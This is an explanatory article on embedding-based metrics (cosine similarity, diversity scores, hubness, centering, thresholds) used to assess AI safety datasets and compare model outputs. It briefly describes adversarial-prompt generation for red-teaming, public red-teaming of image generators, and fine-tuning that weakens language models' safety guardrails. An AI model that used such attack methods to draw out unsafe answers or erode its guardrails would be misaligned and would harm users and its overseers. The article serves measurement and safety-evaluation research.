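# Embedding-Space Metrics for Safety Datasets and Model Outputs: Uses, Distortions and Validation

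## What embedding metrics are and how safety work uses them

Embedding-space metrics are scores computed from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model produces to represent texts. Simple arithmetic on two embeddings gives a score for how close the two texts are. In AI safety, the texts are mostly prompts that test whether a language model will behave harmfully, samples of harmful and harmless writing, or models' answers. Researchers cite the scores as evidence that a dataset addresses the intended harm, that it covers varied cases, or that several models answer alike.

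Names for embedding metrics are inconsistent. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, collected 21 embedding-based measures of diversity alone, and found that some were the same computation under different names, while others shared a name but computed different things. It therefore helps to start with the arithmetic.

### From texts to distances

An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, whose length is the same for every text. Encoders used in practice return hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a person usually cannot tell what any single number stands for. The information is in the positions of embeddings relative to each other. Training adjusts the encoder until texts with related content have nearby embeddings, so "How do I pick a lock?" should be closer to "How do I open a door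 without the key?" than to "How do I bake bread?" What counts as related depends on the encoder. Su and colleagues point out that an embedding space can represent style as well as meaning.

Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To get it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

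cosine similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

Suppose, unrealistically, that an encoder returns only three numbers per text: (1, 2, 2) for the lock question, (2, 1, 2) for the door question and (2, −2, 1) for the bread question. Each vector has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. Multiplying the lock and door vectors number by number gives 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. Dividing 8 by the product of the two lengths, 3 × 3, gives a cosine similarity of about 0.89.

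| Pair | Sum of products | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock and door | 8 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Door and bread | 4 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Lock and bread | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Doubling every number in the lock vector would change nothing in the table, since only direction matters.

A score for a whole dataset reduces many such distances to one number. Safety papers have measured diversity both by the mean distance across all pairs and by the mean distance from each text to its nearest neighbour. For these three texts, the mean across all pairs is 0.56. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.11 for lock, 0.11 for door and 0.56 for bread, so their mean is 0.26, less than half as large.

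### Relevance, diversity and similarity

A relevance score helps a researcher decide whether a text is about a given harm or belongs to a given class. It compares the text with a reference, such as a written description of the harm or a prototype, which is the average embedding of a set of examples. The prototype of the lock and door questions is (1.5, 1.5, 2). Each of those questions has a similarity of 0.97 to the prototype, and the bread question has a similarity of 0.23. A researcher could cite these scores as a reason to leave the bread question out of a dataset on break-ins. Some detectors similarly flag prompts that are far from a prototype of safe prompts.

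Relevance scoring often happens early and gets little attention. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes VLSafetyBencher, an automated pipeline that builds safety tests for models that take both images and text. Its raw material came from existing safety datasets, general image collections, image generators and social media. The researchers filtered this material with CLIP, an encoder that places images and text in a shared space, to keep only images with potentially harmful content, which left about 300,000. CLIP then helped match each image to a description of a harm category, with a vision-language model as a cross-check.

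Researchers can also compare whole datasets. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) measures the similarity between representations of a model's original safety-training data and those of its later fine-tuning data. High similarity was associated with weaker guardrails, and low similarity reduced the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%. This is decent evidence that such similarity scores carry information, because the way they are calculated does not force them to correlate with the harmfulness of a model's answers.

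Diversity is a property of a set, and scoring it requires no outside reference. Diversity scores usually support claims about coverage, since passing a thousand varied tests is stronger evidence about a model than passing one test in a thousand wordings. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) computes the cosine distance between each pair of prompts in a dataset and treats an average near 1 as high semantic diversity. The least diverse collection in the review, SafeGenExplicit56k, had distances centred near 0.6. The review suggests that the vision model used to caption the images may have left artifacts in the text. If so, the low score partly reflects the captioning model's style, and the images could be more varied than the captions. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same average to argue that its synthetic harmful scenarios have broader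 coverage than most existing benchmarks.

The mean distance over all pairs is called remote-clique, though some authors use that name for the sum. Safety papers seem to prefer plain descriptions such as "average pairwise cosine distance", and the clearest uses of the name come from work on general synthetic data. In *METASYNTH*, Riaz, Bhabesh and colleagues (2025) had one language model direct several others in writing finance and biomedical documents, and compared the results with documents from a fixed template prompt. In finance, remote-clique was 0.196 for the template, 0.205 for MetaSynth starting from real documents, and 0.219 for MetaSynth starting from keywords. Ordinary web text scored 0.304. In biomedicine, two metrics gave conflicting results for the keyword version. Its remote-clique was slightly lower than the template's (0.228 against 0.230), but its mean distance to the nearest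 neighbour was 35% higher. Riaz and colleagues also noticed that their finance documents clustered around a few topics, including cryptocurrency, and they warn that automatic diversity scores may not match human judgment.

Nearest-neighbour distance is useful for discouraging repetition. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a public exercise in finding prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures, gave participants a "creativity score" based partly on the average distance between each of their prompts and the closest other prompt they had written. This measure required at least five unique prompts, so the organisers could compute it for only 25 participants. They awarded points to the six who were at least one standard deviation above the mean.

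VLSafetyBencher uses the same idea to choose test items. It starts with an empty benchmark and adds one image-question pair at a time. For each candidate, it computes the cosine distance to the closest pair already in the benchmark, and a larger distance raises the candidate's score. Zhu and colleagues average this distance with a term that rewards an even spread over harm categories, then weigh the result against how often the item draws harmful responses and how much models disagree on it. The finished benchmark showed a 70% gap in safety rate between the safest and least safe models. Little of that gap can be attributed to the distance rule, because the disagreement criterion directly selects items that separate models.

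An older example shows how a similarity score can be treated as a measure of diversity. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained one language model to write adversarial prompts, which try to draw unsafe answers, and another to withstand them. To show that the generated prompts did not all repeat a single strategy, Diao and colleagues embedded them and computed their cosine similarity to two reference sets: the project's own training prompts and HH-RLHF, a public collection of test dialogues from Anthropic. Similarity to the training prompts fell from 0.41 for the initial prompt-writing model to 0.35 after three rounds, and Diao and colleagues took the low values as a sign of high diversity.

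The paper is unclear about how these numbers were computed. The main text describes finding each prompt's highest similarity to any item in the reference set and averaging those values, but the appendix gives a formula that averages over all pairs. The published figures fit the appendix formula, since the similarity between the training prompts and HH-RLHF is 0.3699 in both directions. Averaging over all pairs always gives the same value in both directions, whereas averaging the highest values would do so only by coincidence.

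A bigger problem with the inference is that low similarity to another dataset shows only that the prompts are new relative to that dataset. A thousand near-copies of one unfamiliar prompt would also score low. Diversity depends on how similar the prompts are to each other, and the paper's figures suggest that it fell, since this similarity was 0.42 among prompts from the initial model and 0.47 among the pooled prompts from successive rounds. The trend in similarity to other datasets also depends on which dataset is used as the reference. As similarity to the training prompts fell, similarity to HH-RLHF rose from 0.38 to 0.45.

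A similarity score is the natural tool for judging whether particular texts are alike. Its simplest use is removing near-duplicates. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) starts with about 10,000 safety-related prompts and drops those with an embedding similarity above 0.8 to another prompt, along with overlong and non-English ones, which leaves about 3,800.

A more ambitious use is comparing different models' answers. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for signs that a company had shaped its model's answers on topics that touch its own interests. Many such questions have no agreed correct answer, so they compared models with one another. For each question, they took the mean cosine distance between one model's answer and the other models' answers, then averaged over all questions. They tested eight deployed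 models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. Answers from the version of DeepSeek-R1 on its maker's own website were significantly further from the rest, but answers from the same model on Amazon's servers were not. On 100 questions about contentious issues in the United States, neither version stood out, which makes it less likely that the score merely reflected DeepSeek-R1's general writing style.

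Arbabi and Kerschbaum also tested their deviation score on cases where they knew the answer in advance. They fine-tuned a small open model on mixtures in which DeepSeek-R1's answers made up 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the data, with the rest from a contrasting model. The score rose with DeepSeek-R1's share, so it does respond to the difference they were looking for. However, it doesn't show what that difference consists of, and they stress that its absolute value means little on its own. Their baseline models were also mostly Western, and they accept that another selection could change the result.

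All of these uses rely on the same formula, cosine similarity, but whether a high score is good depends on the purpose. When a researcher is checking a text's relevance, high similarity to the target is desirable. Between two items in a test set, it suggests redundancy. Between two models' answers, it is neither good nor bad unless the researcher has a reason to expect the answers to agree or differ.

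### Two meanings of "projection distance"

Some papers report distances after a projection, and the word covers two quite different operations.

An axis projection is the position of an embedding along one chosen direction. A researcher might average the embeddings of unsafe examples, average those of safe examples, and draw a line from the unsafe mean u to the safe mean s. The position of a new embedding x along that line is

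(x − u) · (s − u) / ‖s − u‖²

which is 0 at the unsafe mean and 1 at the safe mean. If the lock question stood in for the unsafe mean and the bread question for the safe mean, the door question would sit at 5/18, or 28% of the way across. Everything about the door question that does not lie along the line drops out of the score.

Researchers use the same method to find directions in the internal activations of language models. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) subtract the average activation for acceptable examples from the average for examples of a fault such as toxicity, using 128 pairs of examples. Their vectors come from the language model that generates the text, whereas an embedding metric normally relies on a separate encoder. They also use the direction to push the model's output towards the fault, so their results do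 not measure how well an axis projection scores a text.

Map distance is the distance between two points after an algorithm has reduced the embeddings to two or three dimensions, usually to plot them. *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)* (2025) uses "project" in this sense when it applies UMAP, a common algorithm for such maps, to representations of safe and unsafe answers and inspects how well the groups separate. The algorithm doesn't need safe or unsafe labels to choose the coordinates, and the map's axes may not correspond to safety. A crude map of the three questions would keep the first two numbers of each vector and drop the third. A new text at (1, 2, −2) would then land at the same point as the lock question, although the cosine similarity between their full vectors is only 0.11. Real mapping methods choose what to discard more carefully, but they also lose some information.

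The distinction matters most when a plot and a number appear together. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) plots safe and harmful prompts along the two directions in which a model's internal representations vary most. It also reports the Bhattacharyya distance between the two groups, a measure of how little two distributions overlap, as an indicator of robustness. Such a distance could be computed from the full vectors or from the two plotted coordinates, and the results can differ.

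### Why researchers use them

Embedding metrics are attractive mainly because they need little compute and labeling. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's score takes one pass through an encoder per answer, with no further training, and rerunning it on the same answers gives essentially the same result. Diversity and similarity scores need no labels, and a relevance score can work with just a description or a modest set of examples.

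Embedding metrics can also score datasets too large for people to compare by hand. A set of 10,000 prompts contains just under 50 million pairs, but the encoder runs only once per prompt, and the remaining arithmetic is fast. Su and colleagues note that human judgments of text diversity are costly, feasible only for small sets, and can be influenced by other things, such as writing quality. Zhu and colleagues say their pipeline can build a complete benchmark within a week without human intervention. That speed would be hard to match if people had to compare each candidate with everything already chosen.

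Because an embedding score takes little compute, it can also serve as the first step in a larger procedure. Arbabi and Kerschbaum use embedding distance as a screening test, then have a language model grade each answer against a written rubric for evasiveness, refusal and framing. The rubric catches distinctions that a single distance can miss, but the model's grades vary with the wording of its instructions and can change from run to run. Arbabi and Kerschbaum consider a finding stronger when both methods single out the same model.

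## Reading a cosine score

The meaning of a cosine score depends on the encoder. Two unrelated sentences score about 0.67 on average with one popular encoder and about 0.04 with another. A score of 0.8 is therefore only a modest step above chance with the first encoder, but good evidence that the texts are related with the second. This difference comes from the embeddings rather than the cosine formula, and largely from what the encoder's training did and did not constrain.

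### When coordinates can be rescaled

The best-known argument against assuming that cosine scores measure similarity comes from recommender systems. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies matrix factorization, which gives every user and every item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors (the sum of products from the cosine formula, without the division by length). Training fits these dot products, not the cosines, to past behaviour.

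Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is 0, which suggests they are unrelated. A user with the vector (2, 3) has predicted scores of 5 for the first film and −1 for the second. If we divide the second coordinate of every film by ten and multiply the second coordinate of every user by ten, the films become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the user becomes (2, 30). All the model's predictions stay the same, including this user's scores of 5 and −1, but the cosine between the films rises to 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98, which suggests they are nearly identical.

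Whether training permits this rescaling depends on its regularization, the penalty that discourages large numbers in the solution. One common penalty applies to the product of the two matrices that define the user and item vectors. Rescaling does not change that product, so every rescaled version is an equally good solution, and the cosines depend on which one the software returns. Another common penalty applies to the user vectors and item vectors separately. Rescaling changes that penalty, so the solution is unique except for rotations, which do not affect cosines.

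Under the first penalty, when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, Steck and colleagues found a permitted rescaling in which every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and three reasonable rescalings gave very different similarities between items. The second penalty gives unique cosine scores, but they leave open whether these are the best measure of semantic similarity. They expect deep models to have similar or worse problems because several kinds of regularization act at once. They did not test a deep model, so this is a conjecture for text encoders.

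*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics of the rescaling objection but blames the training objective. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, rescaling the dimensions unevenly generally breaks that requirement, so the optimizer can't do it. Normalizing after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the angles. For example, dividing (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) by their lengths leaves their cosine at 0.98. Many sentence encoders learn by contrastive training, which pulls matching texts together and pushes other texts apart. This training usually computes its loss on normalized vectors, in which case the paper's argument answers the rescaling objection.

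The proof has a small gap. Bouhsine argues that any uneven rescaling must push at least one vector off unit length. But multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 at length 1, while changing their cosine from 0 to 0.5. Adding a third item at (1, 0) rules out this rescaling, because that item's length would become 1.22. The result therefore holds only if the items are varied enough, as they should be in any realistic collection of texts.

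Even so, normalized training does not determine the overall level of the scores. The usual contrastive loss depends only on the differences between the cosine of a matching pair and the cosines of non-matching pairs. An encoder that gives matching pairs 0.9 and all others 0.7 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.3 and 0.1. This is probably one reason encoders that rank texts about equally well can differ widely in the scores they give unrelated texts.

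A cosine can be well defined and still not track the property a researcher cares about. "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I stop burglars picking my lock?" share a topic and most of their words, so they may well score high, although only one would belong in a dataset on break-ins. Bouhsine writes that the scores of sentence-transformers, a widely used family of encoders, "reflect genuine semantic relationships", but that is an empirical claim that the proof doesn't address.

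Cosine can reflect word frequency as well as meaning. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) used BERT, a language model from 2018, to embed the same word in pairs of sentences. It counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine passed 0.8, a threshold tuned on human labels. Among the most frequent words, people judged 54% of pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% passed the threshold. The effect of frequency remained after controlling for part of speech and the number of senses, and a simple linear correction barely helped. These were single-word embeddings from a model not trained for cosine comparison, so the figures are weak evidence about current sentence encoders. They do show that a threshold can be reasonable on average and still be badly wrong for an identifiable part of the data.

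A safety researcher should first check how the encoder was trained. Unit-length output doesn't show that training made the angles meaningful, since many encoders normalize only at the last step. Activations from inside a general language model deserve more suspicion, because the model's training usually doesn't directly make their angles meaningful.

### A component shared by every embedding

The different levels of "unrelated" can be described geometrically by how much the vectors share. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), each of length 5, with a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. Their difference is unchanged, but most of each vector is now the shared (3, 3).

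Text encoders do this to a varying degree. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 encoders. If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the mean vector would have a length near 0. The actual lengths ran from 0.19 to 0.86. For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine between randomly chosen texts is the square of this length, because averaging the dot product over independent pairs gives the dot product of the mean with itself. Four of the encoders show the spread:

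| Encoder | Length of mean vector | Implied mean cosine, random pairs | Implied mean cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| e5-small | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| bge-base-en | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Ren and colleagues deliberately added encoders with long mean vectors, so their panel overstates how common high baselines are, but the range of baselines it shows is real. With bge-base-en, even a random sample of Wikipedia sentences would have an average cosine distance of about 0.33, far below the value near 1 that *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* treats as high diversity.

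The shared component seems to come mainly from the encoder. For a multilingual version of E5, the mean vector of English text and the mean vector of pooled text from ten languages had a cosine of 0.97. Instructions matter more than language. Some encoders expect a short instruction before each text, and using a classification instruction raised the length of the mean vector from 0.85 to 0.93. This raises the average cosine of random pairs from about 0.72 to about 0.86, with the same encoder and sentences.

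*From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 encoders on 11 document collections and found an even wider range, with the average cosine within a collection going from 0.008 to 0.989. Predictions of search performance based on this average alone had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with actual performance. A high baseline is therefore a weak reason to reject an encoder, but it changes how the encoder's scores should be read.

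Researchers often call this crowding of embeddings *anisotropy*, and many have measured it by the average cosine of random pairs. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, object that average cosine does not measure isotropy. In statistics, a set of points is isotropic if it varies equally in every direction, wherever its centre lies. For example, the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) vary equally along both axes. Adding (3, 3) to each point raises the average cosine close to 1 but does not change their variation. Rudman and Eickhoff also tried a training penalty designed to lower the average cosine, which moved the mean of the embeddings but had no effect on isotropy.

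Their definition is the more careful one, but they support it partly by claiming that the average cosine is 0 whenever the data have a mean of zero. This holds exactly only if the vectors still average to zero after each is scaled to length 1. For example, the four points (3, 0), (−1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a mean of zero, but scaling them gives (1, 0) and three copies of (−1, 0), which average to (−0.5, 0).

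The dispute matters for claims about what makes a good encoder. Studies that relied on average cosine tended to conclude that isotropy helps, while Rudman and Eickhoff, using a measure based on variance, found that *less* isotropy improved performance on most of their tasks. The dispute matters less for reading a score, because the shared component raises every cosine regardless of what it is called. The shared component also complicates comparisons with an average of safe examples, which the section on relevance covers.

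### Hubs

Unlike a shared component, which affects all pairs, hubness affects some texts much more than others. A few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many other points, while some points are not among the nearest neighbours of any. The usual way to detect hubs is to list the k nearest neighbours of every point, for some chosen k, and count how many lists each point appears in. The average count is k, so a point with a count far above k is a hub.

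Explanations of hubness differ. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) presents it as a consequence of high dimension, whatever the distribution. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) give a counterexample in *GICDM*. They drew 20,000 points in 32 dimensions from a bell-shaped distribution and found hubs near its centre, but when they spread the same number of points evenly over a sphere, the hubs disappeared. They favour uneven density as the explanation. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where points are more crowded, so points in crowded regions appear in more than their share of nearest-neighbour lists, and high dimension strengthens this effect. Real texts are never spread evenly, so we should expect hubs, and collecting more text of the same kind won't remove them.

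The clearest recent measurements of hubness come from images and audio. Salvy and colleagues found that, across 17 combinations of encoder and dataset, the 1% of points that appeared most often in lists of five nearest neighbours did so between 4.4 and 16.6 times as often as the average point. Without hubness, this ratio would be slightly above 2. Between 9% and 31% of points appeared in no list.

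There is less evidence on current text encoders. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, embedded 100,000 documents with bge-large-en-v1.5 and looked at which ones appeared in the top ten results for 5,571 test queries. A typical document from the most frequently retrieved 1% appeared in 0.11% of the result lists, or about six, while an average document appeared in 0.01%, or about half a list. With counts this low, some documents would be well above average by luck. Rottach and colleagues found a related pattern in all but one of the 11 collections, where encoders built on generative language models concentrated their results on fewer documents than other encoders did.

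*T-Retrievability* (2025) argues that documents are retrieved unevenly partly because some really are relevant to more queries than others. In a safety dataset, a vague prompt such as "Help me do something illegal" might be a hub simply because it resembles hundreds of others. Hubs can also be present without causing a result. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2026) measured hubness in embeddings used to detect changes in word meaning, and concluded that it did not explain why nearest-neighbour measures worked well there.

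Hubness seems worth checking for whenever a score depends on nearest neighbours, as novelty scores and near-duplicate filters do. An average over all pairs should be less sensitive to it. The check involves counting how often each text appears as a nearest neighbour, which takes a few lines of code, and then reading the twenty or so texts that appear most often.

If those texts have no business being close to so many others, there are corrections. A common one is cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), originally a method for matching words across languages. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) gives the formula for unit-length vectors as

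CSLS(s, t) = 2 cos(s, t) − r(s) − r(t)

where r is a text's average cosine with its k nearest neighbours in the other set, often with k = 10. A hub is close to everything, so its r is large and it loses more. Suppose a prompt has r = 0.70. Its cosine with a hub is 0.80, and the hub's r is 0.78, which gives a corrected score of 0.12. Its cosine with an ordinary text is only 0.76, but that text's r is 0.60, which gives 0.22. The ordinary text is now the closer match.

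*Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that CSLS retrieved the correct translation of a word more often than raw cosine did. Salvy and colleagues compared several corrections on their image and audio data. Scaling vectors to unit length, which cosine does implicitly, lowered the over-representation of the top 1% from 8.8 times the average to 6.0. CSLS lowered it to 3.2, and a method that repeatedly evens out distances to near neighbours lowered it to 1.7. None of these results comes from safety prompts, and a corrected score is even harder to interpret on its own than a cosine.

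### Baselines, centering and thresholds

The most useful scores to report with a cosine are the same encoder's scores for pairs whose relation is already known. Random pairs provide a baseline for unrelated texts, and known paraphrases provide one for texts with the same meaning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random pairs average 0.70 and paraphrases average 0.92. A score of 0.80 is then less than halfway from the random average to the paraphrase average. If random pairs average 0.05 and paraphrases average 0.80, the same score is typical of a paraphrase.

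It is better to report the distributions of random-pair and paraphrase scores than just their averages. An encoder with a high baseline may also have a narrow spread, in which case a gap of 0.05 could separate an ordinary pair from a very unusual one. If the two distributions overlap heavily, the encoder can't reliably tell paraphrases from random pairs for this kind of text. The baseline texts should be embedded with the same instruction and preprocessing as the data.

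How to interpret a score also depends on which random pairs it is compared with. Pairs from general web text show whether the prompts in a set are more similar to each other than ordinary texts are. A stricter comparison uses pairs from the same harm category, to test whether two prompts are more alike than their shared topic and format would make them. Riaz and colleagues used the web text comparison, scoring ordinary web text alongside their synthetic documents. Without that reference, a reader could not tell whether the synthetic documents' scores were low.

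Mean-centering is a further test that takes little compute. The analyst estimates the mean embedding on a large reference corpus, subtracts it from every embedding, and recomputes the cosines. In the earlier example, subtracting (3, 3) from (4, 3) and (3, 4) brings the cosine from 0.96 back to 0. If a conclusion changes after centering, it depended on the shared component and needs a closer look.

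The mean must be computed from texts other than those being compared. Two different points centred on their own mean always have a cosine of −1, because centring places them exactly opposite each other. If n vectors have equal lengths after centring on their own mean, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(n − 1), which is close to 0 for a thousand prompts. The average cosine distance would then be about 1 whether the prompts were varied or were all slight rewordings of one prompt.

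Centering is also unlikely to improve an encoder much. Ren and colleagues tested a similar correction, which removes only the part of each embedding that lies along the mean direction. Text classification clearly improved for 29 of the 38 encoders and clearly worsened for none, but the gains were small. In a separate comparison of five encoders, average performance across tasks rose by 0.08 to 0.69 percentage points for the four with long mean vectors and fell by 0.05 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Whitening, a stronger correction, rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. It reduced performance for all five encoders, by up to 5.18 points, so some of the unevenness evidently carries useful information.

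Any correction to cosine scores should be tested on the pairs it is meant to improve. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (2026) corrected raw cosines from four image encoders on three collections, and in all twelve cases the gain was larger among close neighbours than among random pairs. In one case the gain was 0.019 on close pairs but only 0.002 on random pairs, which on its own would suggest that the correction had failed. Near-duplicate filtering concerns only close pairs, so a test on random pairs of prompts could miss a correction's benefit or harm.

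This matters most in practice when setting a threshold. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* uses a cutoff of 0.8 for near-duplicates, which may suit its encoder. But that cutoff would be only 0.13 above the average for unrelated Wikipedia sentences with bge-base-en, and 0.76 above it with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Even an update can invalidate a cutoff, since the average for random pairs roughly halves from bge-base-en to bge-base-en-v1.5. A threshold should never carry over from one encoder to another. It is safer to label a few hundred pairs from the dataset, choose the cutoff that best separates them, and repeat this whenever the encoder or its instruction changes.

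## Choosing an encoder

Two encoders can support opposite conclusions about the same texts. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same topics. It computed the mean pairwise cosine distance once with all-mpnet-base-v2, which mainly reflects what a text is about, and once with Style-Embedding, which mainly reflects how it is written.

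| Encoder | Human essays | Language-model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Style | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The two sets look equally diverse with the semantic encoder, but with the style encoder the models' essays are only about a quarter as far apart as the human ones. Both results are plausible, since the topics were the same and the human essays presumably had far more authors than there were models. But a researcher who used only one encoder might conclude that language models write as diversely as people, or that they don't, depending on which encoder it was.

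### How training shapes distances

Most current encoders are trained contrastively, so their distances depend heavily on which texts counted as a match during training. Paraphrase training matches sentences that have the same meaning, so differences in wording should have little effect on distance. Retrieval training matches a query with a document that answers it. One article on how locks fail could answer both "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I stop burglars picking my lock?", so retrieval training may do little to separate the two questions. Style encoders are typically trained to match texts by the same author, which reduces the effect of topic on distance.

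None of these objectives removes all the other differences between texts. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedding as a mixture of the property a researcher wants to measure and nuisance variables such as topic, style and length. It points out that cosine similarity can fail even if the encoder perfectly separates the property from these variables.

Cosine similarity can mostly measure topic even when a classifier could identify intent perfectly from the same vectors. Suppose that one group of coordinates represents intent and another represents topic. For every text, the intent part has length 1 and the topic part has length 3, so the whole vector has a squared length of 10. Two prompts with the same topic and opposite intents then have a cosine of (−1 + 9)/10, or 0.8. Two prompts with the same intent and unrelated topics have a cosine of (1 + 0)/10, or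 0.1.

An extreme case on safety data comes from speech. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) looked for harmless spoken questions whose embeddings were close to those of harmful prompts. With the audio encoder from Whisper, a speech-recognition model, a question about the polio vaccine was closest to a request for hacking instructions. Some unrelated pairs had a distance of zero, apparently because the synthetic voices sounded alike. Reading a few nearest neighbours would catch an error this large.

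### Comparing values within one encoder

Encoders differ in how far apart they place unrelated texts, so each has its own distance scale. The human essays' distances of 0.348 under the style encoder and 0.825 under the semantic encoder therefore do not show that the essays varied less in style than in content.

When the same encoder embeds both datasets, their values are on the same scale, so a difference between them can be meaningful. The gap between 0.348 and 0.089 is therefore informative, provided that the essays received the same preprocessing.

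Rescaling makes scores from different encoders somewhat easier to compare. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, tested eleven encoders on safety prompts and found that the average cosine of random pairs ranged from 0.09 to 0.72. They adjusted each score with the formula

normalized cosine = (cosine − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the encoder's average for random pairs. A random pair then scores about 0, and identical texts score 1. For one group of matched prompts, the raw averages work out at about 0.69 with SBERT-all and 0.90 with ST5-Base, but the normalized averages are 0.65 and 0.64.

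The formula corrects for the average score of random pairs but not for the spread, which is much smaller with ST5-Base (a standard deviation of 0.043) than with SBERT-all (0.109). So although the two encoders gave nearly equal normalized scores, the matched prompts were about 4.2 standard deviations above the random average with ST5-Base and 5.4 with SBERT-all. It is safer to compare encoders by how well each separates pairs that should be far apart from pairs that should be close.

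### Negation and reversed instructions

The evidence on negation comes from general text and from instructions for software and clinical work, not from datasets of harmful prompts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) shows that all-mpnet-base-v2 places "Global warming is real" closer to "Global warming is a hoax" (cosine similarity 0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most of the general-purpose encoders it examined also rated a negated headline too close to the original.

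Further training can reduce the problem. Truong and colleagues trained the same encoder on 248,000 examples to place a hedged version of a sentence closer to the original than a negated version is. The cosine with the "hoax" sentence fell to 0.39, and the cosine with the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85. The encoder's score on NevIR rose from 8.10% to 40.56%. That test requires ranking two contrasting documents correctly for each of two queries, and guessing would score 25%.

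The improvement came with a small drop in the average score over 56 general datasets, from 58.79 to 57.14, and larger drops in clustering, from 43.69 to 36.88, and retrieval, from 43.10 to 35.75. These losses might be acceptable for checking whether answers contradict each other, but probably not for mapping the topics in a dataset.

A cosine threshold used as a safety check can miss reversed instructions. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a production system meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed meaning. The system missed all 56 harmful changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug." That pair had a cosine of 0.9608, and the system flagged only pairs below 0.60. The system scored worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", and on changed quantities.

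Frias found that the usual way of testing whether encoders can represent negation exaggerates how badly they do. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by changing most of the words. Frias measured word overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Overlap with the original was about 0.72 for the reversals and about 0.06 for the paraphrases, so the test confounds meaning with wording.

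Frias therefore built a second comparison in which agreeing and disagreeing pairs had similar word overlap. AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen disagreeing pair is further apart than a randomly chosen agreeing pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the unmatched comparison, AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases (nine encoder configurations on two tasks). With matched overlap, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. In direct comparisons of reversals with paraphrases at high overlap, the two best configurations scored between 0.79 and 0.90.

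These figures rest on only ten pairs per condition, all from one project, so the ranking of encoders is uncertain. They are still good evidence that encoders differ in how well they represent reversals. They don't show that a better encoder would fix the production system, where reversals and paraphrases keep their natural difference in wording. When Frias swapped in the encoder that had done best in the audit, the system still did no better than chance.

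### Harmful and harmless intent

Kim and colleagues documented confusion between harmful and harmless intent on safety prompts. They compared each harmless but dangerous-sounding prompt in the XSTest benchmark with a similar harmful prompt. Where the benchmark had no harmful counterpart, they added one, for a total of 250 pairs.

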